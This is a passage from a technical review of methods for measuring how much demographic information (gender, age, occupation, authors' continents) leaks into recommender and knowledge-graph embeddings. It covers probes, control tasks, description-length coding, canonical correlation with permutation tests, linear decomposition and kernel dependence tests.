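| Guo and colleagues | 2 | Accuracy, balanced sample | 72% | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 | Balanced accuracy | 64–68% | 33% |
| Resheff and colleagues | 7 | Accuracy, natural mix | 44.9% | 34.7% |
| Bose and Hamilton | 7 | F1, natural mix | 0.412 | 0.367 |

*EXTRACT* splits users at age 50. The 72% is for the younger group, and the figure for the older group is about 68%. Yu and colleagues used three groups (under 25, 25 to 35 and over 35). They report averages over several attributes, and the scores for age alone, calculated from those averages, are 68% for neural collaborative filtering and 64% for the other two recommenders. Bose and Hamilton report a micro-averaged F1 score, which equals accuracy when every user belongs to exactly one group. Their baseline is the score for always predicting the largest group.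 It differs from the baseline in the row above, probably because they tested on only about 604 people, among whom the largest age group happened to be slightly more common.

Using seven age groups makes leakage look weaker for two reasons. The first is that a near miss is scored the same as a large error. If a probe puts a 34-year-old in the 35 to 44 group, it has picked up a good deal about her age, but the prediction is scored as wrong. With two groups split at 50, the same prediction would be correct.

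A probe's accuracy can understate leakage when the age bands keep their natural proportions. Suppose 8% of users are in one age band and 35% are in the largest, and one user's vector triples the odds of the small band relative to the large one. The odds are now 24 to 35, so the most accurate guess is still the largest band. The probe therefore gives the same answer, and has the same accuracy, as it would if the vector contained no information about this user's age.

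Bose and Hamilton's result for age is weak evidence by itself. The gap between 0.412 and 0.367 amounts to about 27 people, a little over twice the typical chance variation for a test group the size of theirs. Resheff and colleagues found a 10-point margin using the same seven age bands and cross-validation over the whole dataset, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Occupation is the hardest of the three attributes to predict. Guo and colleagues reached 59% in a two-way test with a baseline of 50%. Bose and Hamilton's probe scored 0.146 over the 21 occupations, against 0.126 for always naming the most common one. The difference is 12 correct answers out of 604, which could well be chance. The best evidence for a leak over all 21 occupations comes from Yu and colleagues, whose probe reached a balanced accuracy of 11.4% on LightGCN vectors. That is more than twice the 4.8% expected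 from guessing, but the probe would still be wrong about most people.

### Music and short videos

For music, Escobedo and colleagues used a sample of LFM-2b with 8,663 people, 7,012 of them men. Always guessing "man" would be right 81% of the time, so plain accuracy would be even less informative here than for films. They report balanced accuracy, which for MultVAE was 67.0% on this sample and 69.8% on MovieLens-1M. Li and colleagues also found less leakage in music than in MovieLens-1M, with accuracies of about 65% for both of their recommenders, but these scores were close to those for the smaller MovieLens-100K.

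The music results are well above the AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57 that Wu and colleagues measured on a much larger set of Last.fm users. Li and colleagues kept only users with at least 120 interactions, and long listening histories leave more traces of taste in the vectors. They also used a neural network, whereas Wu and colleagues used a linear classifier. Either difference could have raised the scores, so no single score can be taken as the rate at which music embeddings leak gender.

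Probes barely beat guessing on KuaiSAR, one of the datasets in *LEGO*. It records searches and recommendations for 25,473 people (after filtering) on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. The company encrypted the user attributes before releasing the data, so outsiders don't know what they stand for. For one attribute with eight categories, where guessing gives 12.5%, the probe's balanced accuracy was between 13.3% and 14.9%, depending on the recommender. Leakage depends on whether an attribute is related to behaviour, and this one may have little to do with which videos people watch.

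### Has the probe only learned the task?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score might reflect what the probe has learned from the labels more than what the vectors contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this well-known objection about language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers were training probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors a model computes for each word in a sentence, and they took high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned grammar.

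To test this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have got much of its score by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity this way.

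The objection is much weaker for user embeddings. Memorising works in the language test because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible control score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. In a properly split test of user embeddings, no test user appeared in training, so that share is zero. If genders are assigned at random, a probe that memorises every training user will still predict new users' genders only at chance accuracy.

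*Refit the Probe* compared its probes with control probes of the same capacity, whose labels were shuffled between whole sequences. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

Shuffling the labels is still worthwhile for recommenders because it can reveal mistakes in the test. If a probe trained on shuffled genders beats the baseline, some users may be in both the training and test groups with the same shuffled label, or the researcher may have tried many probes and kept the one that did best on the test users. Researchers can also probe the vectors from before training, as in the check described earlier for *EXTRACT*.

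*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as very unlike real language, because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one, so the vectors must have been contributing too. Selectivity therefore partly measures how easily words can be told apart in a given set of vectors.

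The objection partly holds for user embeddings. The concept of gender comes from the probe's labels rather than the recommender, so a score of 73% doesn't show that the recommender contains anything like a gender variable. This matters for claims about how the system works, but much less for privacy, because an attacker with some labelled users can train the same kind of probe.

### Counting the effort as well as the score

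Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort a probe needs to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and effort together by treating the test as a problem of sending a message. Alice and Bob both have all the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The more the vectors reveal about the labels, the fewer bits she needs.

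In the version called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | zᵢ)

where n₁ is the number of users in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p(aᵢ | zᵢ) is the probability that the latest probe gave to user i's true label before Bob received it. The sum covers everyone after the first block. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

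Suppose there are 3,200 users, half of them women. Without the vectors, Alice needs 3,200 bits to send their genders. Now suppose that a probe can eventually reach 73% accuracy with either of two sets of embeddings, at which point she needs about 0.84 bits per user. The probe reaches that accuracy after 100 labelled users with the first set, but with the second it does no better than chance until it has 1,600.

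| | Sent uncompressed | Sent with the probe's help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of embeddings | 100 bits | 3,100 × 0.84 = 2,604 bits | 2,704 bits |
| Second set of embeddings | 1,600 bits | 1,600 × 0.84 = 1,344 bits | 2,944 bits |

An ordinary test would give both sets the same score, but the first is a greater privacy risk because an attacker would need to know the gender of only 100 people.

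Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe along with the labels. A large, complicated probe takes more bits to send, so it shortens the total message only if it predicts the labels well enough to make up for those bits. In their experiments, the two codes led to the same conclusions.

Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech tags with random tags, as Hewitt and Liang had done. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an ordinary probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the vectors contained more information about random tags than about grammar. They also used an online code to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the tags given the vectors. It took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, which suggests the opposite.

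*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applies the online code to demographic information in text. The film and music studies in this section instead report accuracy, F1 or AUC, which reveal little about how many labelled users an attacker would need. The online code would be easy to add, because it only requires training the same probe on larger and larger groups of users.

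### Why a failed probe doesn't prove that nothing leaks

A successful probe sets a lower limit on leakage. In a balanced sample, a probe that is right 73% of the time implies that

I(z; a) ≥ 1 − H(0.73) ≈ 0.16 bits

where H(0.73) is the uncertainty, 0.84 bits, about an answer that is right 73% of the time. The *EXTRACT* vectors therefore contain at least 0.16 of the 1 bit needed to determine a user's gender in such a sample. The true figure may be higher, because a better probe, or the same probe with more labelled users, might find more. No probe can provide an upper limit in this way. If a probe scores 50%, the lower limit is zero, which is true of any set of vectors.

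*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) makes the same point about vectors that language models compute from clinical text. It describes probing as a standard way to measure leakage but warns that a stronger attacker may still recover the attribute when the probe's score is low. The study tries to predict which of five equally common racial groups is recorded in a patient's file. In addition to a basic probe, it uses a multi-layer network and attacks on the system's outputs.

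Because one kind of probe may miss a leak that another detects, researchers usually use several. Resheff and colleagues tested some of their vectors with linear and nonlinear support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between groups), a decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees, as well as their original probe.

In Li and colleagues' paper, one attempt to remove gender from the NMF vectors for MovieLens-1M lowered the network's accuracy from 75.7% to 59.8% but raised that of the boosted trees from 71.7% to 99.97%. The network had been the stronger classifier on every dataset before removal, so a researcher who had kept only the network would have concluded that most of the leak was gone.

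## Correlation and decomposition tests

A probe scores one attribute at a time. In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues added two tests that handle several at once. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how strongly a set of attributes correlates with the embeddings. Linear decomposition checks whether the average vector of a group, such as women aged 25 to 34, is close to the sum of a gender vector and an age-band vector.

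### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA starts from two tables with one row per user. The attribute matrix A has a column for every attribute value and contains only zeros and ones. The embedding matrix U contains the vectors. With made-up numbers, three rows might look like this:

| User | Woman | Man | Under 35 | 35 or over | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.9, 0.3) |
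| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.7, 1.1) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.2) |

CCA gives every column of A a weight and every column of U a weight. Each user then has two scores, one calculated only from attributes and one only from the embedding. The method chooses the weights that make the two scores correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max corr(A w_A, U w_U)

It then computes a second pair of scores, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until no columns are left. Statisticians call these pairs components.

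If gender is the only attribute, CCA works much like a linear probe, and the result of one can be converted into the result of the other. Under the normality assumption used earlier, 73% probe accuracy on a balanced sample corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 on the full MovieLens-1M dataset. With several attributes, CCA also finds the combination of them that the vectors reflect most strongly, which an auditor might not have thought to test.

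The weights give some idea of what that mixture is. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the second component had positive weights for "female", the age band starting at 18, and coordinates 34 and 10 of the embedding. The coordinate numbers probably apply only to that training run, because another random start could put the same information in other coordinates. The attribute weights are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding the same amount to the weights for "female" and "male" raises every user's score equally and leaves the correlation unchanged.

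### Comparing the result with shuffled data

CCA searches through all possible weights, so it finds some correlation even between unrelated tables, and a correlation of 0.1 might mean nothing. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* notes that a standard formula for testing significance requires both sets of variables to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A column of zeros and ones doesn't meet that requirement.

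Guo and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the correlation for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of A, so that each user gets the attributes of a random other user.
3. Run CCA again on the shuffled data, choosing new weights.
4. Repeat the shuffle 100 times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling whole rows breaks only the link between attributes and embeddings. It preserves the number of women, the number of people in each age band and any relationship between gender and age. CCA can overfit the shuffled data as easily as the real data, so the comparison is fair.

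If b of the m shuffles do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the obvious alternative, b/m, is wrong. If attributes and embeddings are unrelated, the real pairing is just another random pairing, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of ranking first among itself and 100 shuffles. If it beats all 100 shuffles, the p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.0099, not zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof in which the extra 1 comes from adding the original order to the list of permutations.

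With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, however large the real correlation is. Reaching 0.001 requires 999 shuffles, which take little compute for a dataset of this size.

The limit matters more when someone tests many attributes. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will score higher on the real data than on every shuffle. An auditor who tested 200 unrelated user attributes with 100 shuffles each should expect about two to look significant by chance.

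Simple shuffling can also produce too many false positives if the auditor adjusts the data first. In MovieLens-1M, for example, men rate more films than women, so an auditor might reasonably subtract the effect of the number of ratings before looking for gender. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an adjustment makes the rows depend on one another, which causes the false positives. It also reports problems with simple shuffling for CCA even without an adjustment. The first component is the safest to rely on, because later ones depend on what the earlier ones have already explained.

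### How strong is the correlation on MovieLens?

In *EXTRACT*, the correlation between attributes and embeddings was higher for the real pairing than for any of the 100 shuffles. In the 2025 paper, the correlations in the early components of TransE embeddings grew during training to about three times the shuffled level. The paper lists gender, age and occupation as the attributes, but its matrix has only nine columns. Two genders and seven age bands would fill all nine, leaving none for occupation.

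"Three times the shuffled level" is hard to interpret without knowing that level. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, give a formula from which it can be estimated. For n users, vectors of m numbers and k independent attribute columns, the largest correlation between unrelated tables is about

√( (m/n)(1 − k/n) ) + √( (k/n)(1 − m/n) )

The nine columns count as seven here, because the last gender and the last age band follow from the others. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large tables, so the results below are approximate. The last column gives an estimate, from another of their formulas, of how strong a true correlation must be to raise the largest measured correlation above the chance level.

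| Users | Numbers per vector | Largest correlation by chance | Weakest true correlation that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,040 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 6,040 | 768 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 600 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 600 | 768 | 1.00 | None |

The first row matches the MovieLens test. If the shuffled correlations were near 0.12, the real ones were around 0.37. With this moderate correlation, the score from the embedding would account for about 14% of the variance in the score from the attributes. The correlation is in the same range as the 0.48 implied by the *EXTRACT* probe, which used a different scoring function.

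In the last row, each vector has more numbers than there are users, so CCA can always find weights that reproduce any attribute perfectly. When Guo and colleagues applied their tests to sentences, they skipped CCA for the language model Llama for this reason. They had 2,458 sentences and 4,096 numbers per vector, so every correlation would have been exactly 1.

### Overfitting with long vectors

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can find strong but spurious correlations when vectors are long relative to the number of samples. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated a well-known analysis that used CCA to link brain connectivity to symptoms, with about 1.3 patients per variable. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was significant in a permutation test, and both fell to about zero on held-out patients.

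The original researchers had also selected the brain measurements that correlated most strongly with symptoms before running CCA, and they did not repeat that step in their significance test. Someone testing a recommender could make the same mistake by training ten sets of embeddings, choosing the one with the highest correlation and shuffling only that one, when a valid test would repeat the selection in every shuffle.

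Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data with known correlations to see how many people CCA needs. The number of people per feature, counting the columns of both tables, mattered most. With too few people, the measured correlation was too high and the weights changed from one sample to the next. Cross-validated correlations were too low by a similar amount. Reporting both correlations would give a rough range.

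*Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* lists suggested minimums of 10, 42 and 50 participants per feature. The MovieLens test meets all three, with 6,040 users for 59 columns, or about 102 users per column. If each vector had 768 numbers, the same dataset would provide fewer than 8 users per number, below even the lowest minimum.

The correction for overfitting is therefore small on MovieLens. By Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formula, a measured correlation of 0.37 corresponds to a true one of about 0.36. With only 600 users, the same true correlation would produce a measured one of about 0.47. Shuffling keeps the significance test valid in both cases, but it doesn't correct the size of the correlation.

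Some statisticians use sparse CCA for long vectors, which sets most of the weights to zero. According to *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025), researchers using existing sparse methods have to choose between speed and statistical rigour. Bykhovskaya and Gorin add that researchers should check whether sparsity suits their data. It may not suit user embeddings, where gender seems to be spread thinly over many coordinates.

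### Splitting a group's vector into gender and age

For linear decomposition, each row stands for a group of users instead of one user. Guo and colleagues divided the MovieLens users into 14 groups, one for each combination of two genders and seven age bands, and averaged the embeddings in each group. They then looked for a matrix X that solves

A X = U

X has one row for each attribute value, so it contains a vector for "woman", a vector for "man" and seven vectors for the age bands. Multiplying A by X adds up the vectors that apply to each group. If the equation held exactly, the average vector for women aged 25 to 34 would be the "woman" vector plus the "25 to 34" vector.

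There is usually no exact solution, because nine vectors have to reproduce 14 averages. The pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of dividing by a matrix, gives the X with the smallest total squared error. In a companion paper, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, write it as

X = (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ U

This version works only if no column of A is a linear combination of the others. Here the two gender columns add up to 1 in every row, and so do the seven age columns, so the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. The general pseudo-inverse still works, but it gives only one of many equally good solutions. Adding any vector to both gender vectors and subtracting it from every age vector leaves the sums unchanged, so the "woman" vector is meaningful only relative to the "man" vector.

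An example with four groups and two numbers per vector shows how the method predicts a group that it has not seen.

| Group | Average vector |
|---|---|
| Younger women | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Older women | (0.8, 0.9) |
| Younger men | (−0.6, 0.1) |
| Older men | Held out |

Among women, going from the younger to the older group adds (−0.2, 0.7). If the age difference is the same among men, the average for older men should be

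(−0.6, 0.1) + (−0.2, 0.7) = (−0.8, 0.8)

Suppose the true average is (−0.9, 0.7). Each number is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

The same arithmetic appears in a famous result about word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Critics have objected that such examples are often cherry-picked. Guo and colleagues avoid this by scoring every group and comparing the result with shuffled data. The method and one of its scores come from *On Compositionality in Data Embedding* (2023), which tested the method on sentences and knowledge graphs.

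If a shuffle swaps the labels of older women and older men in the example, the prediction for the group now labelled "older men" is (−2.5, 0.6), but its actual average is (0.8, 0.9). The squared error rises from 0.02 to 10.98.

But four groups would be too few for a real test. A third of all possible shuffles, such as the one that swaps women and men at both ages, leave the error unchanged, so the p-value could never be convincingly small. With 14 groups, fewer than one shuffle in eight million does.

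### The decomposition results

Guo and colleagues used three scores. The first is squared error, and the second is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. The third is retrieval accuracy, the share of groups whose predicted vector is closer to their own average than to any other group's.

They ran the test on gender and age, and then again with occupation added, which gave 241 groups. The 2023 results were:

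| Attributes | Pairing | Squared error | Cosine | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | Real | 0.47 | 99.8% | 0.79 |
| Gender, age | 100 shuffles | 1.11 to 2.11 | 96.5% to 99.0% | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Gender, age, occupation | Real | 17.87 | 97.1% | 0.23 |
| Gender, age, occupation | 100 shuffles | 18.90 to 19.56 | 96.2% to 96.8% | 0.00 to 0.08 |

For gender and age, the method identified 11 of the 14 groups from the real data and no more than two from any shuffle. When occupation was included, the method still did better on the real data than on any shuffle, but it identified fewer than a quarter of the groups.

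Both 2023 papers report these results. *Compositional Fusion* describes them as leave-one-out results, meaning that each group's vector was predicted only from the other groups. *EXTRACT* doesn't mention leaving groups out. Leaving them out matters because in a fit to all 14 groups, each group's own average supplies 57% of its reconstruction, which guarantees some of the agreement.

The 2025 paper used leave-one-out testing for gender and age. The squared error was 0.04, the cosine similarity 0.97 and the retrieval accuracy 0.94, all better than the shuffled results at p = 0.01. The 0.94 may be an average over several runs, because a single pass over 14 groups would give 0.93 with 13 correct answers and 1 with all 14.

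The drop in error from 0.47 to 0.04 is probably not a tenfold improvement, because *Compositional Fusion* defines the error as a total over the whole matrix, while the 2025 paper defines it for one group at a time. Divided among 14 groups, 0.47 is about 0.03 per group. Squared error also depends on the length of a model's vectors, so comparing it across models is risky even when the definitions match.

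### A significant result can be a small one

Both decompositions beat all 100 shuffles, so they have the same p-value, but their effect sizes are very different. The real error was less than half the lowest shuffled error with gender and age, but only 5% below it when occupation was added. In a similar case from the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues split word embeddings into roots and suffixes. The predicted vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the real ones, which was still better than every shuffle.

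Cosine can also mislead in the other direction, by making a weak result look strong. A score of 97.1% is high, but shuffled attributes reach 96.8%. Both scores are high because every group's average vector contains the tastes of the average user, and the differences between groups are small by comparison. For example, the average vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite signs in the only coordinate where they differ, yet their cosine similarity is 98%. Guo and colleagues found an extreme case in an untrained version of the language model BERT, where both the real and the shuffled pairings scored 0.988.

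For comparing the layers of a language model, the 2025 paper uses a more informative measure:

(real cosine − shuffled cosine) / (1 − shuffled cosine)

This measure is the real data's improvement over shuffled data, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For the 2023 MovieLens results, it is between 0.80 and 0.94 for gender and age, depending on which shuffle is the reference. With occupation included, it is between 0.09 and 0.24. Subtracting the overall average vector before calculating the cosine would also remove the part that all groups share.

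The poor result for occupation doesn't necessarily mean that occupation has little effect on the embeddings. The 14 groups based on gender and age have 431 users each on average, but the 241 groups that also include occupation have only 25, so their averages are much noisier. Of the 294 possible combinations of gender, age band and occupation, 53 have no users, so many of the others are probably tiny.

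### Averages of groups are easier to predict than people

The test behind the 2025 results leaves out and predicts the average vector of a whole group, not the vector of a new user. It therefore doesn't establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that user embeddings generalise to "new users' gender and age attributes".

Decomposition could succeed almost perfectly on group averages even if the vectors revealed very little about any individual, because averaging cancels most of the variation between people. If men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations on one coordinate, that coordinate is enough to guess a person's gender correctly only 54% of the time. But the average of 431 people has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the same difference is about four times the noise in a group's average.

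The probe result suggests that gender explains little of an individual user's vector. A correlation of 0.48 means that gender accounts for about 23% of the variance in the best weighted sum of coordinates. In the bell-curve model, gender accounts for none of the variance in the other 49 independent directions of a 50-number vector. If users vary equally in all 50 directions, gender explains about 0.5% of the differences between their vectors. That is enough to guess gender far better than chance, but too little to describe a person's embedding as a gender vector plus an age vector.

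The behavioural modes of Kozaczuk and colleagues allow more variation in personal taste. Each synthetic shopper had two to six of 75 modes, and modes with overlapping behaviour, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista", point in similar directions. In that model, each group's average is the sum of a gender part and an age part if the gender gap in each mode is the same at every age.

Decomposition adds to a probe by indicating whether the difference between men and women in the embeddings depends on age. A good fit to the group averages suggests that the difference is similar for teenagers and pensioners. A poor fit suggests that it changes with age, though Guo and colleagues point out that missing attributes can also make the fit poor.

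CCA avoids the problem with averages because each user has a row. *Embedding Relational Representations*, Guo's 2025 doctoral thesis, presents the two methods together as a way to detect sensitive information at both the group and the individual level. For MovieLens, the evidence about individuals comes from CCA and the probe.

### Leaks that linear tests miss

CCA and linear decomposition can both miss a nonlinear leak. Suppose that younger women and older men average +1 on some coordinate, while older women and younger men average −1, and that all four groups are the same size. Women then average 0, as do men, younger users and older users. Neither method would find anything, although the coordinate carries information about gender for anyone who knows a user's age. CCA would find this leak if A had a column for every combination of gender and age.

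Extra columns don't always help. In the earlier example with women near 0 and men split between −1 and +1, both groups have the same average, so the correlation with gender is zero whatever weights CCA uses.

*Compositional Fusion* acknowledges the limitation by distinguishing the information present in a vector from the information that a certain class of functions can extract. It may be easy to prove that no linear function can extract gender but impossible to prove that gender is absent, and the paper suggests that the first proof may be enough in practice. Whether it is enough depends on who uses the vectors. An attacker, or another team in the same company that receives the vectors as inputs, can train a neural network, which isn't limited to linear functions.

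Kernel methods can detect nonlinear dependence. The best known is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of users. In effect, it measures whether users with similar vectors tend to have the same attribute. One common version is

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K(i, j) L̃(i, j), summing over all pairs of users i and j

K(i, j) is the similarity of two users' vectors, usually exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. L(i, j) is 1 if the users have the same attribute and 0 otherwise. The tilde means the row and column averages have been subtracted. With this K and L, and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent.

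In the example with men at both ends, if there are equal numbers of men and women and σ is 0.5, two users of the same gender have an average similarity of 0.75, because all the women are alike and each man is like half of the other men. A man and a woman have a similarity of 0.14. HSIC is about 0.15, so it detects the leak even though the correlation is zero.

The main drawback is the number of user pairs. MovieLens-1M has about 36 million, counting each pair in both orders, which is manageable, but the Last.fm dataset with 360,000 users has about 130 billion. The result also depends on the choice of σ, and a result of 0.15 has no simple interpretation, so researchers still need to compare it with results from shuffled data. In long vectors, the distances between users tend to become similar, which makes a faint leak harder to detect.

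Other tests estimate the mutual information I(z; a) directly. Some estimators measure whether each user's nearest neighbours share the user's attribute more often than expected. Others train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of vectors and attributes from shuffled ones, and calculate an estimate from how well it succeeds. Both can detect nonlinear dependence, and their estimates are in bits, which makes them easier to interpret than HSIC. For instance, an estimate of 0.3 bits for gender on MovieLens-1M would be about a third of the 0.86 bits needed to determine every user's gender.

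These estimates can be unreliable with long vectors and few users. With 6,040 users and 50 numbers per user, even a user's nearest neighbour may be quite far away. Neural estimators need tuning, can overfit, and may vary between runs. Many of them estimate a lower bound on the mutual information, so a result near zero, like a failed probe, doesn't rule out leakage.

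## Evidence from citation networks and general knowledge graphs

In *EXTRACT*, Guo and colleagues also tested a graph of scientific papers, withholding the conference where each paper appeared. Other researchers have tried to predict authors' locations, papers' subjects and the gender of people described in Wikipedia. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023, and much of it concerns labels that are not personal.

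### Predicting a paper's conference

The graph, KG20C, covers 20 leading AI conferences and contains 5,407 papers, 8,060 authors, 692 affiliations (such as universities) and 1,920 domains (research topics). Guo and colleagues trained vectors for all of these on four kinds of triple: an author belongs to an affiliation, an author wrote a paper, a paper cites another paper, and a paper belongs to a domain. They left out every link between a paper and its conference.

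For this graph they used a margin loss:

L = Σ max(0, γ + S(f′) − S(f)), with γ = 6

A true triple f adds nothing to the loss once it scores at least 6 points higher than its corrupted version f′. If the true triple scores 10 and the corrupted one 7, the loss is 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

The trained vectors were only moderately good at link prediction. When the model ranked candidates to complete a held-out triple, the right answer came first 7.5% of the time and in the top ten 29% of the time (Hits@10). The right answer's average rank was about 1,370, compared with 4,107 for untrained vectors. The task is hard partly because a paper may cite dozens of others. About a third of the triples share their head and relation with another triple, so other correct answers may take up some of the top ten places.

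A logistic regression trained on the paper vectors predicted the correct conference for 55% of papers. The baseline was 13%, presumably the share of the largest conference, since a random guess among the 20 conferences would be right only 5% of the time. The same kind of probe scored 15% on untrained vectors, so nearly all of the gain over the baseline came from training the vectors on the links.

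### Which links reveal the conference

Domain links are probably the most informative about a paper's venue. A paper on machine translation is far more likely to appear at a language conference than at a robotics one, and papers that share a domain get similar vectors, just as users who rate the same films do. Authors also tend to return to the same conferences, so a paper's authors connect it to other papers from the same venue. Citations mostly stay within a field. Affiliations are two links away from a paper and probably add less, although a laboratory that specialises in computer vision will send much of its work to the same few venues.

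Guo and colleagues don't report any runs that leave out one kind of link, so their result doesn't show how much each kind contributes. They also don't compare the probe with a classifier given a paper's list of domains directly. If such a classifier also reached 55%, the vectors would add nothing to what anyone could work out from the topics.

### What a stand-in attribute can show

Guo and colleagues use conference as a stand-in for a protected attribute, writing that "we could pretend" it should be hidden from people assessing a researcher's career. They also suggest a more practical use in a search engine, which would avoid returning papers only from groups of authors who cite one another.

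Stand-ins for protected attributes have advantages for testing a method. In KG20C, for example, every paper has a conference label, and these labels are public and pose no privacy risk. They are also almost certainly correct, whereas the genders in MovieLens are unchecked.

The KG20C experiment shows that a simple classifier can recover a withheld label from citation structure, but not that an author's gender or age can be recovered in the same way. Conferences choose papers largely by subject, which the graph records explicitly, whereas gender is much more loosely related to what someone studies. The probe also used the vectors of papers, which have no gender or age. A test of personal attributes would need the authors' vectors and reliable data on those attributes.

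### Authors' continents, but not their gender or age

Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, tested an attribute of authors, the continent of their affiliation, which had five possible values. They used DBLP, a computer science bibliography, to build a graph of 3,980 people who had published in eight machine learning and data mining venues, and linked any two who had written a paper together. The continent where someone works may differ from where they come from, but it is closer to a personal attribute than a conference is.

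*DeBayes* measured leakage by calculating an AUC for each continent against all the others, then averaging these with more weight on continents with more authors. Both a logistic regression and a nonlinear support vector machine could separate the continents, and the support vector machine still separated them well after an attempt to remove the continent information. The paper also covers gender, age and occupation, but only for MovieLens-100K users.

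*FairDrop* (2021) used the same co-authorship graph with several kinds of classifier. Leakage scores were higher when the classifier received both linked authors' vectors than when it received only one. Someone who has the whole set of embeddings may therefore learn more than a test on single vectors suggests.

An author's continent is easy to recover because people mostly write papers with colleagues nearby. Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out that sensitive attributes often correlate with the communities in a graph. Buyl and De Bie suggest that the DBLP graph has many neighbourhoods in which everyone has the same attribute value. The graph is also sparse, with an average of 3.5 co-authors per person.

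To see how much this sorting matters, suppose there are two equally large groups and each author has three co-authors. Each co-author independently has the same chance of belonging to the author's own group. The rule is to guess that an author belongs to the same group as most of their co-authors.

| Chance that a co-author is in the same group | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% |
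| 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% |

Continent probably belongs near the bottom of this table. Gender is likely much nearer the top, since men and women often write papers together. An embedding might still pick up gender from differences in research topics, but the results for continents are little help in estimating how strong that effect would be.

None of these studies tests whether embeddings of citations or co-authorship reveal an author's gender or age. *Networked Inequality* (2023) is related, but it studies bias in link prediction and labels papers rather than authors. It labels papers in a large citation graph as American or Chinese, two groups whose citation networks are known to be stratified. It built this dataset because few real graphs come with suitable sensitive attributes.

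The lack of gender labels is a large part of the problem. *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* (2025) uses data from DBLP and the American Physical Society, neither of which includes a gender field. The study sends authors' names to two commercial services, which return "male", "female" or "unknown" with a confidence between 0.5 and 1. If a service labels someone male with a confidence of 0.9, the study treats that person as having a 90% chance of being a man.

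A probe trained on guessed genders would be harder to interpret. Suppose it predicts true gender correctly for 73% of people in a balanced sample, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy would be 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 68%. Non-random errors could instead raise the measured accuracy. If a service that guesses gender from names is less accurate for names from one region, a probe could use geographic information in the vectors to predict the service's mistakes, which would look like gender leakage.

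### Gender and location in friendship graphs

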